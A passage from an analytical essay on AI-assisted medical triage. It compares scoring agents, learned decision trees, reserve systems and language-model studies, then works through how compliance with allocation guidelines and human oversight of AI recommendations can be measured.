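The breach is easiest to see when the operator has views only on traits that should not count. For example, a moderately ill care worker aged 50, of average fitness, caught the virus on duty. His guideline traits add up to +1, so his score is 2 + 1/5 = 2.2 and he gets a ward bed. If he is single and the operator ranks women above men and married parents above single people, the sum of his traits falls by 2 to −1. His score is then 2 − 1/5 = 1.8 and he is sent home, although his illness, age and job are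 the same. The real Dutch protocol bars teams from considering sex and has no step for marital status, so the agent breaches the protocol by following the operator's instructions exactly.

The experimenters designed it this way to measure moral as well as normative control. A hospital that only wanted compliance could fix those two terms at zero, but removing an improper influence from a neural network would be much harder.

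Even if the operator has no preferences, the agent would not reproduce the real protocol, which the experimenters had simplified for their participants. A severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness who is not a care worker scores 2.9, so the agent's rules send that patient to the ward even when all three intensive care beds are empty. In the protocol, age matters only when doctors must choose between patients who tie on every earlier criterion. The protocol also applies its tie-breakers in strict order, so an eligible care worker aged 70 goes ahead of a 15-year-old. In the agent's sum, with fitness equal, the care worker gains 0.1 and the teenager 0.2. Anyone who turns the ordered list into a sum has to decide how much a dangerous job counts relative to age, which the protocol's drafters never had to do.

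### Rules learned from patients, and units set aside

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) derives its rule from patient data, whereas van den Bosch and colleagues chose their own weights. Twenty-six American states had guidelines for allocating scarce resources, but clinicians, policy makers and ethicists had written them from expert opinion, and no hospital had used them. Nobody knew how many lives the guidelines would save, and it would be unethical to ration ventilators in a trial to find out.

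Grand-Clément and colleagues model a patient as moving between states of health. The chance of each move depends on the patient's present state and on what the doctors do, such as starting or stopping ventilation. Each combination of state and action has a penalty, and the method searches for a policy that keeps the expected penalty low. Doctors may be unable to read the best policy in such a model, so the researchers allowed only policies that doctors can write as small decision trees, in which a few questions about the patient lead to an action. The tree is the rule itself, so it needs no separate explanation. Doctors go through it again each time they reassess the patient.

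The researchers built the model from the records of 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators at an academic medical centre in New York City, then simulated shortages. Their decision trees led to up to 25 percent fewer excess deaths (deaths associated with the shortage) than New York State's 2015 guideline or first come, first served. The trees also excluded fewer patients than the state's guideline did.

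A doctor can apply such a tree at the bedside, and a member of the public can read it and object to one of its questions. An obvious one to object to is age, which predicts COVID-19 outcomes well but which ethicists disagree about using. Anyone can see whether the tree uses age, but it is much harder to check whether its questions are the right ones. The 25 percent saving comes from a simulation based on one medical centre. The search for the tree also considers one patient at a time and accounts for the shortage only through the costs, which somebody has to set.

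A learned tree is also an alternative to the official guideline rather than a way to apply it. A New York doctor who followed the tree would breach the state's guideline whenever the two differed, even if more patients survived as a result. Following the tree would count as compliance only if the state adopted it. In the Netherlands, a policy that reconsiders each patient at intervals could also breach the national protocol, which forbids taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

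A reserve system avoids weights by setting aside some units of a resource for a category of patients, such as care workers, and ranking patients separately within each category. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) presents a reserve system as the remedy for the problems of priority points in a pandemic. Sönmez traces the influence of this work on the allocation of COVID-19 treatments in Pennsylvania and Massachusetts, on American vaccine rollouts and, after the pandemic, on Oregon's guidance for crisis care.

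A reserve can pass an inspector's count and still have no effect on who gets treated, so it is harder to audit than it seems. Suppose a hospital has ten courses of a drug, reserves five for care workers, and offers the other five to everyone, sickest first. Five of the ten sickest patients are care workers, including two of the five sickest.

If the program fills the reserved half first, the five sickest care workers get those courses, and the open half goes to the five sickest remaining patients, none of whom is a care worker. These are the same ten patients who would have received the drug without a reserve, because they are the ten sickest. If the program fills the open half first, two care workers get the drug there and five more get it from the reserve, for a total of seven. Both orders give five reserved courses to care workers, so a guideline that reads only "reserve half" permits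 either.

Such mistakes can last for years. According to Sönmez's history of Boston's school admissions, unintended consequences effectively eliminated a priority for neighbourhood children from 2005 to 2013. An auditor of a medical reserve would therefore need to know the order in which the program fills the units, and it would help to rerun the allocation without the reserve.

### Language models without a guideline

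All the systems above contain a rule that people can inspect. A language model can give an answer without being given a rule, so researchers have studied which priorities its answers reflect.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One experiment used eight invented patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Earlier, 289 people had compared these patients in all 28 possible pairs, and the researchers gave each model the same pairs 30 times.

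People generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, so they would choose a young heavy drinker over an old light drinker if their health was the same. Many of the models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the light drinker, whatever the patients' age and health, while both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. People were more willing to trade one factor against another, and some preferred an older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer.

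The models' answers also showed less indecision than people's. In 14 choices that varied age, drinking and number of dependants, about 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent for eight of the models. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the scenarios and the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still far less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

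According to Penn State's account of *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the human participants had no specified medical training, so the study measures agreement with lay opinion, not compliance with guidelines. The Dutch tie-breakers are as rigid as the models' priorities, so rigidity alone is not a fault. A hospital would worry instead that each model had its own order of priorities, which no authority had chosen. It is less clear whether the weight given to alcohol would breach a guideline. The AMA forbids physicians to consider a patient's contribution to the illness but lets them consider the likelihood of benefit, and heavy drinking could be relevant to both.

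*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a later experiment by three of the same four researchers, removes that ambiguity. It tested 12 newer models in August 2026, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The two patients were identical except that one had a history of drinking, smoking or drug use, and the description made the medical effects of the habit equal. Of the people who had answered the same question, 67.6 percent gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. Models did so 9.4 percent of the time with reasoning switched on and 24.7 percent without it, and most nearly always left the choice to chance.

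This seems to contradict the earlier finding about coin flips. The researchers tested whether the wording explained the difference, but the models also chose chance when the option read "flip a coin". Their explanation is that the two patients differed only in a fact that the models did not use to decide. The models rated the patient as responsible for the habit to almost exactly the same degree as people did, but they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale where people averaged 3.9.

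The Dutch protocol and the AMA both exclude a patient's role in causing their own illness as a criterion, and the Dutch teams settle remaining ties by lot. Most of the models gave the answer that complies with these guidelines, while about two thirds of people did not. Training the models to agree more closely with people would have made them less compliant.

However, the prompt contained no guideline, so the models conformed only because of their own tendencies. Llama 4 Scout chose the patient without the habit almost every time. A hospital could go from complying with a guideline to breaching it by switching models, even if its instructions stayed the same.

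### Teaching by example, and steering

One remedy is to show a model decisions made by the person whose judgment it should follow. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried this with a mild form of scarcity, in which two patients need to see a doctor and the model picks who goes first. Kohane, a physician, judged 200 pairs and used his choices as the standard. He then asked three models to judge the same pairs, before and after showing them 100 of his other decisions. The scores are kappa values, which measure agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

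| Model | Before the examples | After the examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

All three models started not far above chance, and two got worse. Each figure is an average of only three runs with a wide spread, so the ranking of the models means little. But Gemini and Claude also gave less consistent answers from one run to the next after seeing the examples, so a patient's place in the queue would depend partly on which run was used.

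The models did much better when the patients came from clearly different groups, such as people with well-controlled chronic conditions and people with heart failure. Claude matched Kohane perfectly on 20 such pairs. He then changed the standard so that any patient with eye pain went first, and Claude's score fell from 1.0 to 0.31. GPT-4o's score fell to 0.17 from the 0.83 it had reached with the help of examples. The new rule was simple, but Kohane taught it by example instead of stating it. Allocation guidelines contain many similar exceptions, such as the Dutch priority for certain care workers, and a model might never infer them from past decisions in which they seldom came up.

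Kohane also gave the models Persad and colleagues' list of ethical principles and asked which ones they had used. Gemini said one choice favoured the worst off because the patient was older, but on that list the worst off are the sickest or the youngest. An operator who read only the name of the principle would have thought the choice followed the list.

A more direct approach is to tell the model what kind of decision-maker to be. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 medical triage scenarios in which each possible answer shows a high or low level of some attribute. One of the six attributes is "protocol focus", the tendency to follow a protocol instead of making exceptions for the circumstances. Someone with a high protocol focus follows it even when that seems to waste time or cause unhappiness.

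To steer a model, they added a description of the attribute and the level they wanted to its instructions. In the full version of the method, they drew five answers with the model instructed to be high on the attribute and five with it instructed to be low. An answer counted for the choice it gave if it came from the instruction they wanted the model to follow, and against that choice if it came from the opposite instruction. Their best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, gave the wanted answer about half the time without instructions. With the full method, it did so 83 percent of the time for a high level and 86 percent for a low one.

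Those figures are averages over all six attributes. Hu and colleagues list protocol focus among the easier attributes, but only three of the 62 scenarios test it, far too few for a hospital to draw conclusions from. The method also works equally well for increasing or reducing attention to the protocol. An operator could even use it to give more weight to "moral desert", which favours patients who were not to blame for their injuries. The Dutch protocol and the AMA both rule out that criterion.

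### Giving the model the guideline itself

These models are now old, and none of the studies gave them a written guideline to apply. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a written guideline for telephone triage in October 2026. A nurse who takes such calls works through a list of questions, from signs of an emergency down to complaints that the caller can treat at home. The first "yes" determines whether the caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or something else.

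The study compared four arrangements on 566 invented cases, each a short note like one a nurse would write during a call. The model answered from its general knowledge, searched the web before answering, read the full text of the relevant guideline and then decided, or answered the guideline's questions one at a time. In the last arrangement, the model picked one of 314 guidelines and answered yes or no to every question, and a fixed rule, rather than the model, then determined the outcome from the first "yes".

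| Arrangement | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Guideline text in the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Guideline question by question | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the gain comes from giving the model the right text. Going question by question adds a little accuracy and a good deal of accountability, because a nurse can trace every outcome to one question and one answer and check that answer against the note. On a subset of 50 cases, this method was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 94.4 percent for a panel of five expert nurses. Over ten runs on the same 50 cases, with the outcomes grouped into five levels of urgency, it got 47 right every time. The model working from general knowledge got 12 wrong every time, so asking again would not have corrected those errors.

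The test somewhat overstates the system's accuracy, because the organisation that wrote the guidelines also wrote the cases and designed each one to test a particular question. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy fell to 41 and 58 percent. Clinical experts judged that those cases left out details needed to apply the guidelines, so a nurse would have asked the caller another question. The program cannot ask questions, and it treats anything missing from the note as absent.

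Telephone triage assesses urgency, and callers do not lose an ambulance to someone with a higher score, so the result does not show that a model can compare patients for one bed. The Dutch tie-breakers are also an ordered list, though, so a language model could extract the facts from two patients' files while ordinary code applied the tie-breakers in order. The code would never give a teenager priority over an eligible care worker, which the weighted sum can do.

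The program would then be most likely to go wrong on the facts about the patient. The Dutch priority for care workers depends on how they were exposed to the virus. If a patient's admission note lists only "nurse", a program that treats missing information as a "no" will deny her the priority even if she qualifies, and its record will show that it applied the list correctly. Clinicians would probably have asked her how she was exposed. If notes are less complete for some groups of patients than for others, these errors will also affect some groups more than others.

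### Can a model of human values fill the gaps?

The guideline itself leaves some choices open, such as whether to favour a fit older patient or an unfit younger one. One proposal is to ask people to choose between the patients in many invented pairs, fit a model to their answers and use the model to settle the remaining cases. Supporters say this would be faster and could reflect people's values without some of the limits of human judgement. It might also be fairer than leaving the choice to the conscience of whoever is on duty.

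The scoring agent is a small version of this idea, but its questions were too simple. Better questions may not be enough. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Their answers did not fit well with two assumptions of the usual models, that a person has stable preferences and that each trait adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

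Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise varied a trait's weight with its level. Someone might think, for instance, that age is irrelevant until about 70 and very important afterwards. A model that subtracts the same amount for every year of age will rank a 30-year-old above a 50-year-old, which this person never intended, and will penalise an 80-year-old too little. Participants also simplified hard choices by ignoring most of the traits, in different ways. Four changed an opinion during the interview. Six were unsure of some answers, and some of those six said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

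A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, can represent a threshold at 70, but that solves only part of the problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* trained several models on the first 30 of 40 choices made by each of 132 people, then tested the models on the last ten. A decision tree was right 78 percent of the time, and the best language model, Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, improved from 58 to 77 percent. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. But a hospital that used such a model to fill gaps would still get nearly a quarter of people's choices wrong.

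It is also unclear whose values the model should contain. If each doctor has a personal model, as each participant had a personal agent in the Dutch experiment, a patient's chance of a bed depends on who is working that night. Consistency is one of the main reasons for having a guideline, so personal models seem a poor way to complete one. Averaging everybody's answers avoids this inconsistency but may produce a policy that nobody holds, including the people who said they were unsure.

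In the kidney choices of August 2026, two thirds of people favoured the patient without the bad habit, so a model that captured public opinion perfectly would bring back a consideration that guidelines exclude on purpose. This suggests that a value model could lawfully fill a gap in a guideline only by choosing among the options the guideline leaves open, without using any trait it bars. Some apparent gaps are already covered by a rule, such as the Dutch lottery, and a value model used there would replace that rule.

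Thirteen of Keswani's 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. That would require software that can identify which cases to hand back. Under dynamic task allocation, the Dutch agent did this crudely, by returning patients to the operator whenever their triage scores were within half a point of each other. If the scores use only the guideline's traits, those of equally ill patients can differ by at most one point. The operator would therefore get back a large share of the hard choices when there are already too many patients.

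Training language models on people's choices has not worked much better for teaching them when to hesitate. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the models started to flip coins after this training, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. The models also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip.

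## How can compliance be scored?

A hospital can score a formula, a language model, a doctor or any mixture of them in the same way, by counting how many of their decisions the guideline allows. Somebody first lists the options that the guideline permits for each patient. The compliance rate is then the share of decisions that picked an option on the patient's list:

compliance rate = decisions within the allowed options ÷ all decisions

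For the 2025 Dutch experiment, Van den Bosch and colleagues showed all 64 patient cards, 16 for each of four rounds, to an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience. For each patient, he judged whether sending them to intensive care, the ward or home would be compliant, and explained why. If he allowed only intensive care, a participant's choice of the ward counted as a breach.

Some lists contain several options because guidelines leave questions open. For example, one rule may favour a fit older patient while another favours an unfit younger one. A lenient assessor would say that the doctor complies either way. A strict one would say that either choice breaks a rule, and a third might leave such cases out of the count. Suppose 10 of an operator's 50 decisions involve these conflicts, and 30 of the other 40 comply. The lenient assessor would report 80 percent compliance, the strict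 one 60 percent and the third 75 percent. The lenient reading seems the fairest, since nobody can disobey a guideline that gives no answer. But those ten decisions don't show how well the operator follows rules, so an honest report would state how many there were.

Longer lists also make it easier to comply by luck. With three destinations, someone who chose at random would comply a third of the time if every list had one option, and two thirds if every list had two. A compliance rate of 65 percent would therefore be well above chance in the first case but slightly below it in the second.

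### Who decides what the guideline allowed?

The compliance rate can be no more reliable than the lists used as its reference standard. Ramos, Perondi and colleagues (2016), in *Development of an algorithm to aid triage decisions*, note that intensive care triage has no established gold standard. They gave nine senior physicians descriptions of 40 real patients from a large hospital in São Paulo and asked them to sort the patients into the four priority levels of an American guideline. When the physicians used their own judgement, any two of them typically chose the same level for 49 percent of the patients. When they answered four fixed questions and a program worked out the level, agreement rose to 64 percent.

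If the hospital scored an operator against just one of those physicians, the operator could therefore match only half of the verdicts and still do as well as another physician would. Judging whether a compliance rate is low requires knowing how often a second expert would have agreed with the first.

Raw agreement can mislead too, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two experts each judge 100 options and give the same verdict on 80. If each expert allows half the options, chance would produce about 50 matches, so kappa is (80 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.6. If each allows 90 of the 100, chance would produce about 82 matches, so 80 matches is slightly worse than chance. For the São Paulo physicians, kappa was 0.51 by judgement and 0.61 with the program.

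The physicians in São Paulo disagreed most about the likely outcome, for which the median kappa was 0.52. They largely agreed on whether a patient needed treatment or monitoring, which other illnesses the patient had and how independently the patient had lived, with median kappas of 0.74 to 0.84. *Single-rater reliability of a three-dimensional instrument for decision-making in tertiary triage* (Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues, 2023) found much weaker agreement among the 29 physicians who completed its survey, which was conducted at five hospitals in southern Germany. Kappa was 0.25 for the chance of survival and 0.33 for the expected length of stay in intensive care.

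The Dutch protocol depends most on those two forecasts, so two experts can interpret its rules the same way and still disagree about which patient should have had the bed. Turning the forecasts into points and adding them up, as a scoring program would, did not improve agreement among the German physicians, which was only 0.13 for the total.

Agreement on a scale of urgency can also exaggerate agreement on compliance. Many triage studies, including the one from São Paulo, use a weighted kappa. *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* explains that this version accounts for how far apart two ratings are, so confusing "emergency" with "routine" lowers the score most. Compliance verdicts don't differ by degree, because the option is either on the list or not. *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, on triage before patients reach hospital, gives an idea of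 the difference. Agreement, on a scale similar to kappa's, was 0.60 with four levels of urgency and fell to 0.47 when the researchers merged the levels into high and low. Between them, the raters had assigned all four levels to nine of the 30 invented patients.

A panel of experts is the obvious remedy. In *Reliability and validity of Chengdu pediatric emergency triage criteria*, nurses' agreement was 0.60 with one another and 0.73 with a team of experts, although the margins of error overlap widely. The São Paulo physicians also agreed better with a consensus of two investigators than among themselves. We would expect this if discussion removes some individual quirks. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that more experts would have improved their standard, but say they used only one for logistical reasons. That expert's session took three hours, so a panel of five would have needed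 about 15 hours of expert time, plus time for discussion. That seems modest, given that the rest of the compliance analysis depends on the resulting figure.

Assessors should also see only what the operator could see. The two São Paulo investigators had the patients' complete records, including what happened afterwards. Such records may be useful for testing a triage tool, but using them to score an operator would be unfair. A doctor who gave the bed to the patient with the better prognosis has complied even if that patient died the next day.

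The number of free beds matters even more. For each patient, Ramos and colleagues asked the physicians whether intensive care would be appropriate if beds were not scarce, and then whether they would give the patient the last bed.

| Priority level | Admission appropriate, no shortage | Would get the last bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1: unstable, needs treatment such as ventilation | 100% | 84% |
| 2: needs close monitoring | 94% | 61% |
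| 3: critically ill, less likely to recover | 95% | 45% |
| 4: generally unsuitable for intensive care | 67% | 17% |

Patients at levels 2 and 3 were almost certain to get a bed when there were plenty, but had a roughly even chance when there was only one. A verdict on such a patient means little unless the assessor knows how many beds were available.

The Dutch nurse knew that code black was in force but not how many beds were left, and he judged each card separately, so he could not apply any rule that compares patients. For example, under the protocol's age rule, a participant who gave the last bed to a 61-year-old committed a breach only if a patient from a younger generation, tied on everything else, was waiting at the time. The 61-year-old's card could not show whether such a patient was waiting. The experimenters acknowledge that experts could have judged each decision in context,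 though this would have taken more work.

### How a shortage limits the score

When assessors ignore the number of beds, a shortage makes full compliance impossible. The Dutch simulation had three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. If the guideline requires intensive care for six of the patients, three of them cannot have it, so the best possible compliance rate is (16 − 3) ÷ 16, or 81 percent. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute their participants' overall rate of 54 percent to the shortage, but checking this would require the best possible rate for each set of patients.

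Suppose six of the remaining patients may go only to the ward and four only home. The operator can then reach that ceiling of 81 percent only by filling the ward with the six moderately ill patients and sending three severely ill ones home. Most doctors would surely put those three on the ward and send home three people who were less ill, but this produces six breaches instead of three and lowers the rate to 63 percent. Because every breach counts the same, the operator scores higher by sending the sicker patients home.

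One solution is to let the list of allowed options depend on which beds are free. The real Dutch protocol specifies who has priority when beds run out, so a patient who loses the comparison and goes to the ward has been treated as the protocol prescribes. All 16 decisions can then comply. On this view, the ceiling reflects the hospital's lack of beds, not the operator.

Lists that depend on free beds also have a weakness. Suppose an operator wrongly gives the last intensive care bed to a moderately ill patient at noon, and a severely ill patient who arrives at one o'clock has to go to the ward. This one mistake counts as two breaches under fixed lists but only one under lists that depend on free beds, because by one o'clock the operator could offer only the ward. The second count is fairer to the operator, but it leaves out the patient who suffered most from the mistake. Reporting both counts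 would keep that patient in the record.

### Does saving a bed improve compliance?

Van den Bosch and colleagues say that participants who broke the guideline to save an intensive care bed for a sicker patient raised compliance for the whole group, although their design could not confirm this. Arithmetic suggests that saving beds usually cannot raise compliance as they measured it. Suppose there is one bed, and the guideline requires intensive care for both A, who arrives in the morning, and B, who is sicker and arrives in the afternoon. Giving the bed to A makes the decision about B a breach, while saving it for B makes the decision about A a breach. Compliance is 50 percent either way, because saving the bed only moves the breach from one patient to the other. If B never arrives, saving the bed lowers compliance from 100 percent to zero. The same applies with more patients, since three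 beds and six such patients leave three breaches whoever gets the beds.

There are two exceptions. If the guideline also allows the ward for A, saving the bed for B makes both decisions compliant, but the operator has only used the freedom that the guideline gave. The second exception involves long stays. Suppose A would need the bed for 20 days, while B, who arrives tomorrow, and C, who arrives in 11 days, would each need it for ten. Keeping A out then causes one breach instead of two. To plan this, the operator would have to forecast arrivals and lengths of stay, and the German physicians could hardly agree on lengths of stay even for patients whose files they had.

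Keeping one patient out of intensive care can save lives if the bed goes to someone who would benefit more. Suppose patient A has a 90 percent chance of surviving in intensive care and an 80 percent chance on the ward, while patient B's chances are 70 and 20 percent. Intensive care raises A's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and B's by 50. A score that weights each decision by this gain reflects the difference, which is lost in a plain compliance rate because it counts every decision equally.

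| | Bed goes to A | Operator saves the bed for B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that comply | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Expected survivors | 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 |
| Weighted score | 10 of 60 (17%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

However, these weights are a choice, and they assume that the guideline aims to save as many lives as possible. The weighted score could reward breaches of a guideline that works differently. For example, the Dutch protocol doesn't allow a doctor to keep a bed empty for someone who has not yet arrived, even if doing so would save more lives. It would be more honest to report survival separately from the compliance score.

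Another approach is to score the whole shift. The assessor works out the fewest or least serious breaches possible with those patients and beds, then measures how much worse the operator did. This suits the experiment quite well, because its instructions were partly about the whole group of patients. But the comparison has to use only what the operator knew at the time. Participants had been told to expect between 12 and 20 patients, so an assessor who knows that exactly 16 came, and in what order, can use that knowledge to find a better plan.

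### Separating the operator's work from the AI's

The compliance rate describes the team, so a good operator with poor software can get the same score as a poor operator with good software. To separate them, an assessor has to score the AI's recommendation as well as the final decision. Suppose the AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 comply with the guideline:

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides | Total |
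|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation complies | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Recommendation is a breach | 14 | 6 | 20 |

If the four overrides in the top row replace an allowed option with a forbidden one, and the six below do the reverse, the final compliance rate is 76 + 6 = 82 percent, two percentage points above the AI's own rate of 80 percent. The operator agrees with the AI 90 percent of the time, but that includes 14 of its 20 breaches. She corrected only the other 6, a correction rate of 30 percent, and wrongly overrode 4 of its 80 good recommendations, or 5 percent.

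Other operators could end up with much the same compliance rate by behaving quite differently.

| Operator | Final compliance | Agreement with AI | Breaches corrected | Wrongful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The operator above | 82% | 90% | 30% | 5% |
| Overrides freely | 82% | 66% | 90% | 20% |

The last operator catches nearly every breach but also wrongly changes 16 good recommendations. She needs to learn when to accept the software's recommendations, while the operator above needs to learn to notice its errors. A hospital that looked only at their shared score of 82 percent would miss this difference and give them the same training.

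Whether an operator helps also depends on how good the AI is. If *a* is the share of recommendations that comply, *c* the correction rate and *w* the rate of wrongful overrides, then:

final compliance = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

With *a* at 80 percent, there are four compliant recommendations for every breach, so the operator raises compliance only if her correction rate is more than four times her rate of wrongful overrides. Hers is six times as high. If the hospital buys better software that complies 95 percent of the time, her correction rate has to be more than 19 times as high. If both her rates stayed the same, she would lower compliance from 95 to about 92 percent. A hospital should therefore measure both rates again after every major update. It should not simply tell operators to accept every recommendation, since the remaining breaches may be the serious ones.

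In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish error detection from the more demanding goal of synergy, where human and AI together do better than either would alone. The 82 percent they reach together is better than the AI's 80, but if the operator would have reached 85 percent unaided, the hospital has paid for a system that worsens her performance. Testing for synergy therefore requires a round in which operators work without the AI, which the Dutch experiment included.

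These measures come from signal detection theory, which researchers developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) applies the theory to a firefighting robot that chooses which decisions to hand to a human. When the robot wrongly keeps a morally sensitive decision, it is a hit if the human steps in and a miss if the human does nothing. Stepping in unnecessarily is a false alarm. The true discovery rate is the share of interventions that were needed, which would be 6 of 10 for the operator with the 5 percent rate of wrongful overrides.

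In triage, a compliance score has to count a person's wrongful overrides of the AI, because such an override may take a bed from the patient whom the guideline puts first. Two of the five experts Verhagen consulted thought false alarms hardly mattered for human control, because a person who intervenes unnecessarily is at least paying attention and taking responsibility. That is reasonable when the intervention only moves a decision from the robot to the human.

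When an operator overrides the AI's recommendation, an assessor also has to record what the operator did instead, because a log that contains only "accepted" and "overridden" cannot show whether the override corrected a breach or replaced it with another.

Correction rates are hard to estimate because they can be measured only when the AI makes an error, and errors are ideally rare. If 6 of 20 errors are corrected, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. If the software breached the guideline once in 100 recommendations, a hospital would need about 2,000 decisions to observe even 20 errors.

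### Finding out why operators miss breaches

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect. A useful log would store the recommendation, the final decision, the time spent, the number of beds free at the time and the version of the guideline in force. With this log and a reference standard, an assessor can calculate every rate above and check whether corrections become rarer towards the end of a night shift. The log doesn't show why an operator accepted a recommendation. In an experiment with 72 people, Verhagen logged agreement as the share of the agent's allocations that participants left unchanged, and treated it as evidence of whether they were intervening actively or complying passively. But this measure can't distinguish someone who checks an allocation and approves it from someone who never looks at it.

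Hospitals can ask operators to record their reasons, as American organ placement staff do with a code when they pass over a candidate. These reasons help auditors find patterns, but people may write them just to complete the form. They also tend to cover only overrides. If operators can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the record will contain the least information about the 14 breaches that the operator let through.

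When breaches are rare, evaluators can plant errors and measure whether people catch them. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a driving simulator with a partly automated car. In each of eight automated drives, the car steered without warning towards a motorcyclist, and the driver had to prevent the crash. Because the researchers had programmed the failure, they knew exactly when it began and could time the response. They also asked drivers after each drive how much control they had felt. Contrary to their prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. The sample was small and drawn from one university community, and the researchers regard the results as preliminary. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat triage doctors' feeling of control as a measure of the errors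 they catch.

A hospital could do the same in simulated shifts by inserting recommendations that a panel has already judged to be breaches. It could hardly do so with real patients unless a safeguard reliably stopped the errors before they reached them. Drills probably also overstate how well the operator performs. George and colleagues had told their drivers that the system might misjudge objects, and something went wrong on every automated drive. Real oversight often involves long stretches of passive watching, which Gaube and colleagues point out people are poorly suited to. Someone who corrects 70 percent of the breaches in an afternoon's drill may well correct a smaller share during a quiet month.

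Replaying cases can show how the AI's recommendations affect doctors' decisions. An assessor gives a doctor the same patient file twice, some weeks apart, once with a recommendation that complies with the guideline and once with one that breaches it. If she follows the recommendation both times, it is determining her decision. The assessor can also change the guideline between the two occasions to test whether her decisions depend on the guideline at all.

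But people are inconsistent even when nothing relevant changes. Bushuven and colleagues hid three duplicates among their 16 cases, changing small details such as a retired patient's former job from bus driver to bricklayer. The physicians' two estimates of the same patient's survival agreed with a kappa of only 0.50 to 0.57. The assessor should therefore present some files twice with the same advice and guideline, to measure how often a doctor changes her mind for no outside reason.

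Finding out why an operator missed a breach requires asking the operator. Gaube and colleagues list what successful monitoring requires, and the list works well as an interview guide. Suppose the software denies a nurse the Dutch priority for care workers who caught the virus on duty, and the doctor accepts this. The screen may not have shown how the nurse was exposed, or the doctor may have overlooked it among 30 other details. The doctor may also have seen it and misread the rule, or understood everything but lacked permission to override the software. The log entry is the same in all four cases, but the remedies range from a new screen to a change in the doctor's authority.

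In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) reached a similar view from their discussion with the five experts. Outcomes can help verify that a person was in control, but the degree of control depends on the reasons behind those outcomes. A high rate of misses might come from too many messages, which calls for a system that sends fewer, or from inexperience, which calls for training.

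Interviews can mislead because people may forget their reasons or make them sound neater than they were. Ratings on a scale are worse. The Dutch participants' ratings suggested they felt in control, yet many told the experiment leader that they found the task difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing. Van den Bosch and colleagues now suggest reconstructing the situation, letting the person make the decision again and asking open questions about it, which would combine a replay with an interview.

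Recent work also tries to combine such evidence into one measure of control. In the experiment with 72 people, Verhagen scored five things from 0 to 1: how much control participants felt, what they knew about the situation when the experimenters paused the task and quizzed them, how well they understood the agent, how often they intervened correctly, and how far they accepted moral responsibility. The final score is the lowest of the five. Someone with 0.9 on four items and 0.3 on interventions gets 0.3, the same as someone with 0.3 on everything, so the experts Verhagen had consulted wanted to see the separate scores too. They also opposed a pass mark.

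The quiz measures something that a compliance rate does not, because an inattentive operator with well-built software can have perfect compliance and still do badly in the quiz. A high control score also doesn't show compliance, since people can be fully in control of a system that breaches the guideline.

The control score also needs a reference standard. To decide which interventions were correct, Verhagen used a moral sensitivity threshold of 4.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Above that level, people in an earlier survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding. A hospital using the method for triage would have to replace the threshold with a list of what its guideline allows for each patient.

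## Do people comply better when an AI advises, shares the work or decides?

In the experiment that tests this most directly, people followed a triage guideline best when they divided the patients with the software, less well when the software only advised them, and worst when they worked alone. Letting the software decide for every patient was not significantly better than working alone. Van den Bosch and colleagues ran the experiment in February 2021 with 21 people who had no medical training, and published it in 2025. Three months earlier, researchers from the same institute, the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, had tried the same arrangements with seven health professionals. They interviewed the professionals but did not score their compliance, so neither study measured compliance among people who would do this job.

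### The simulated emergency unit

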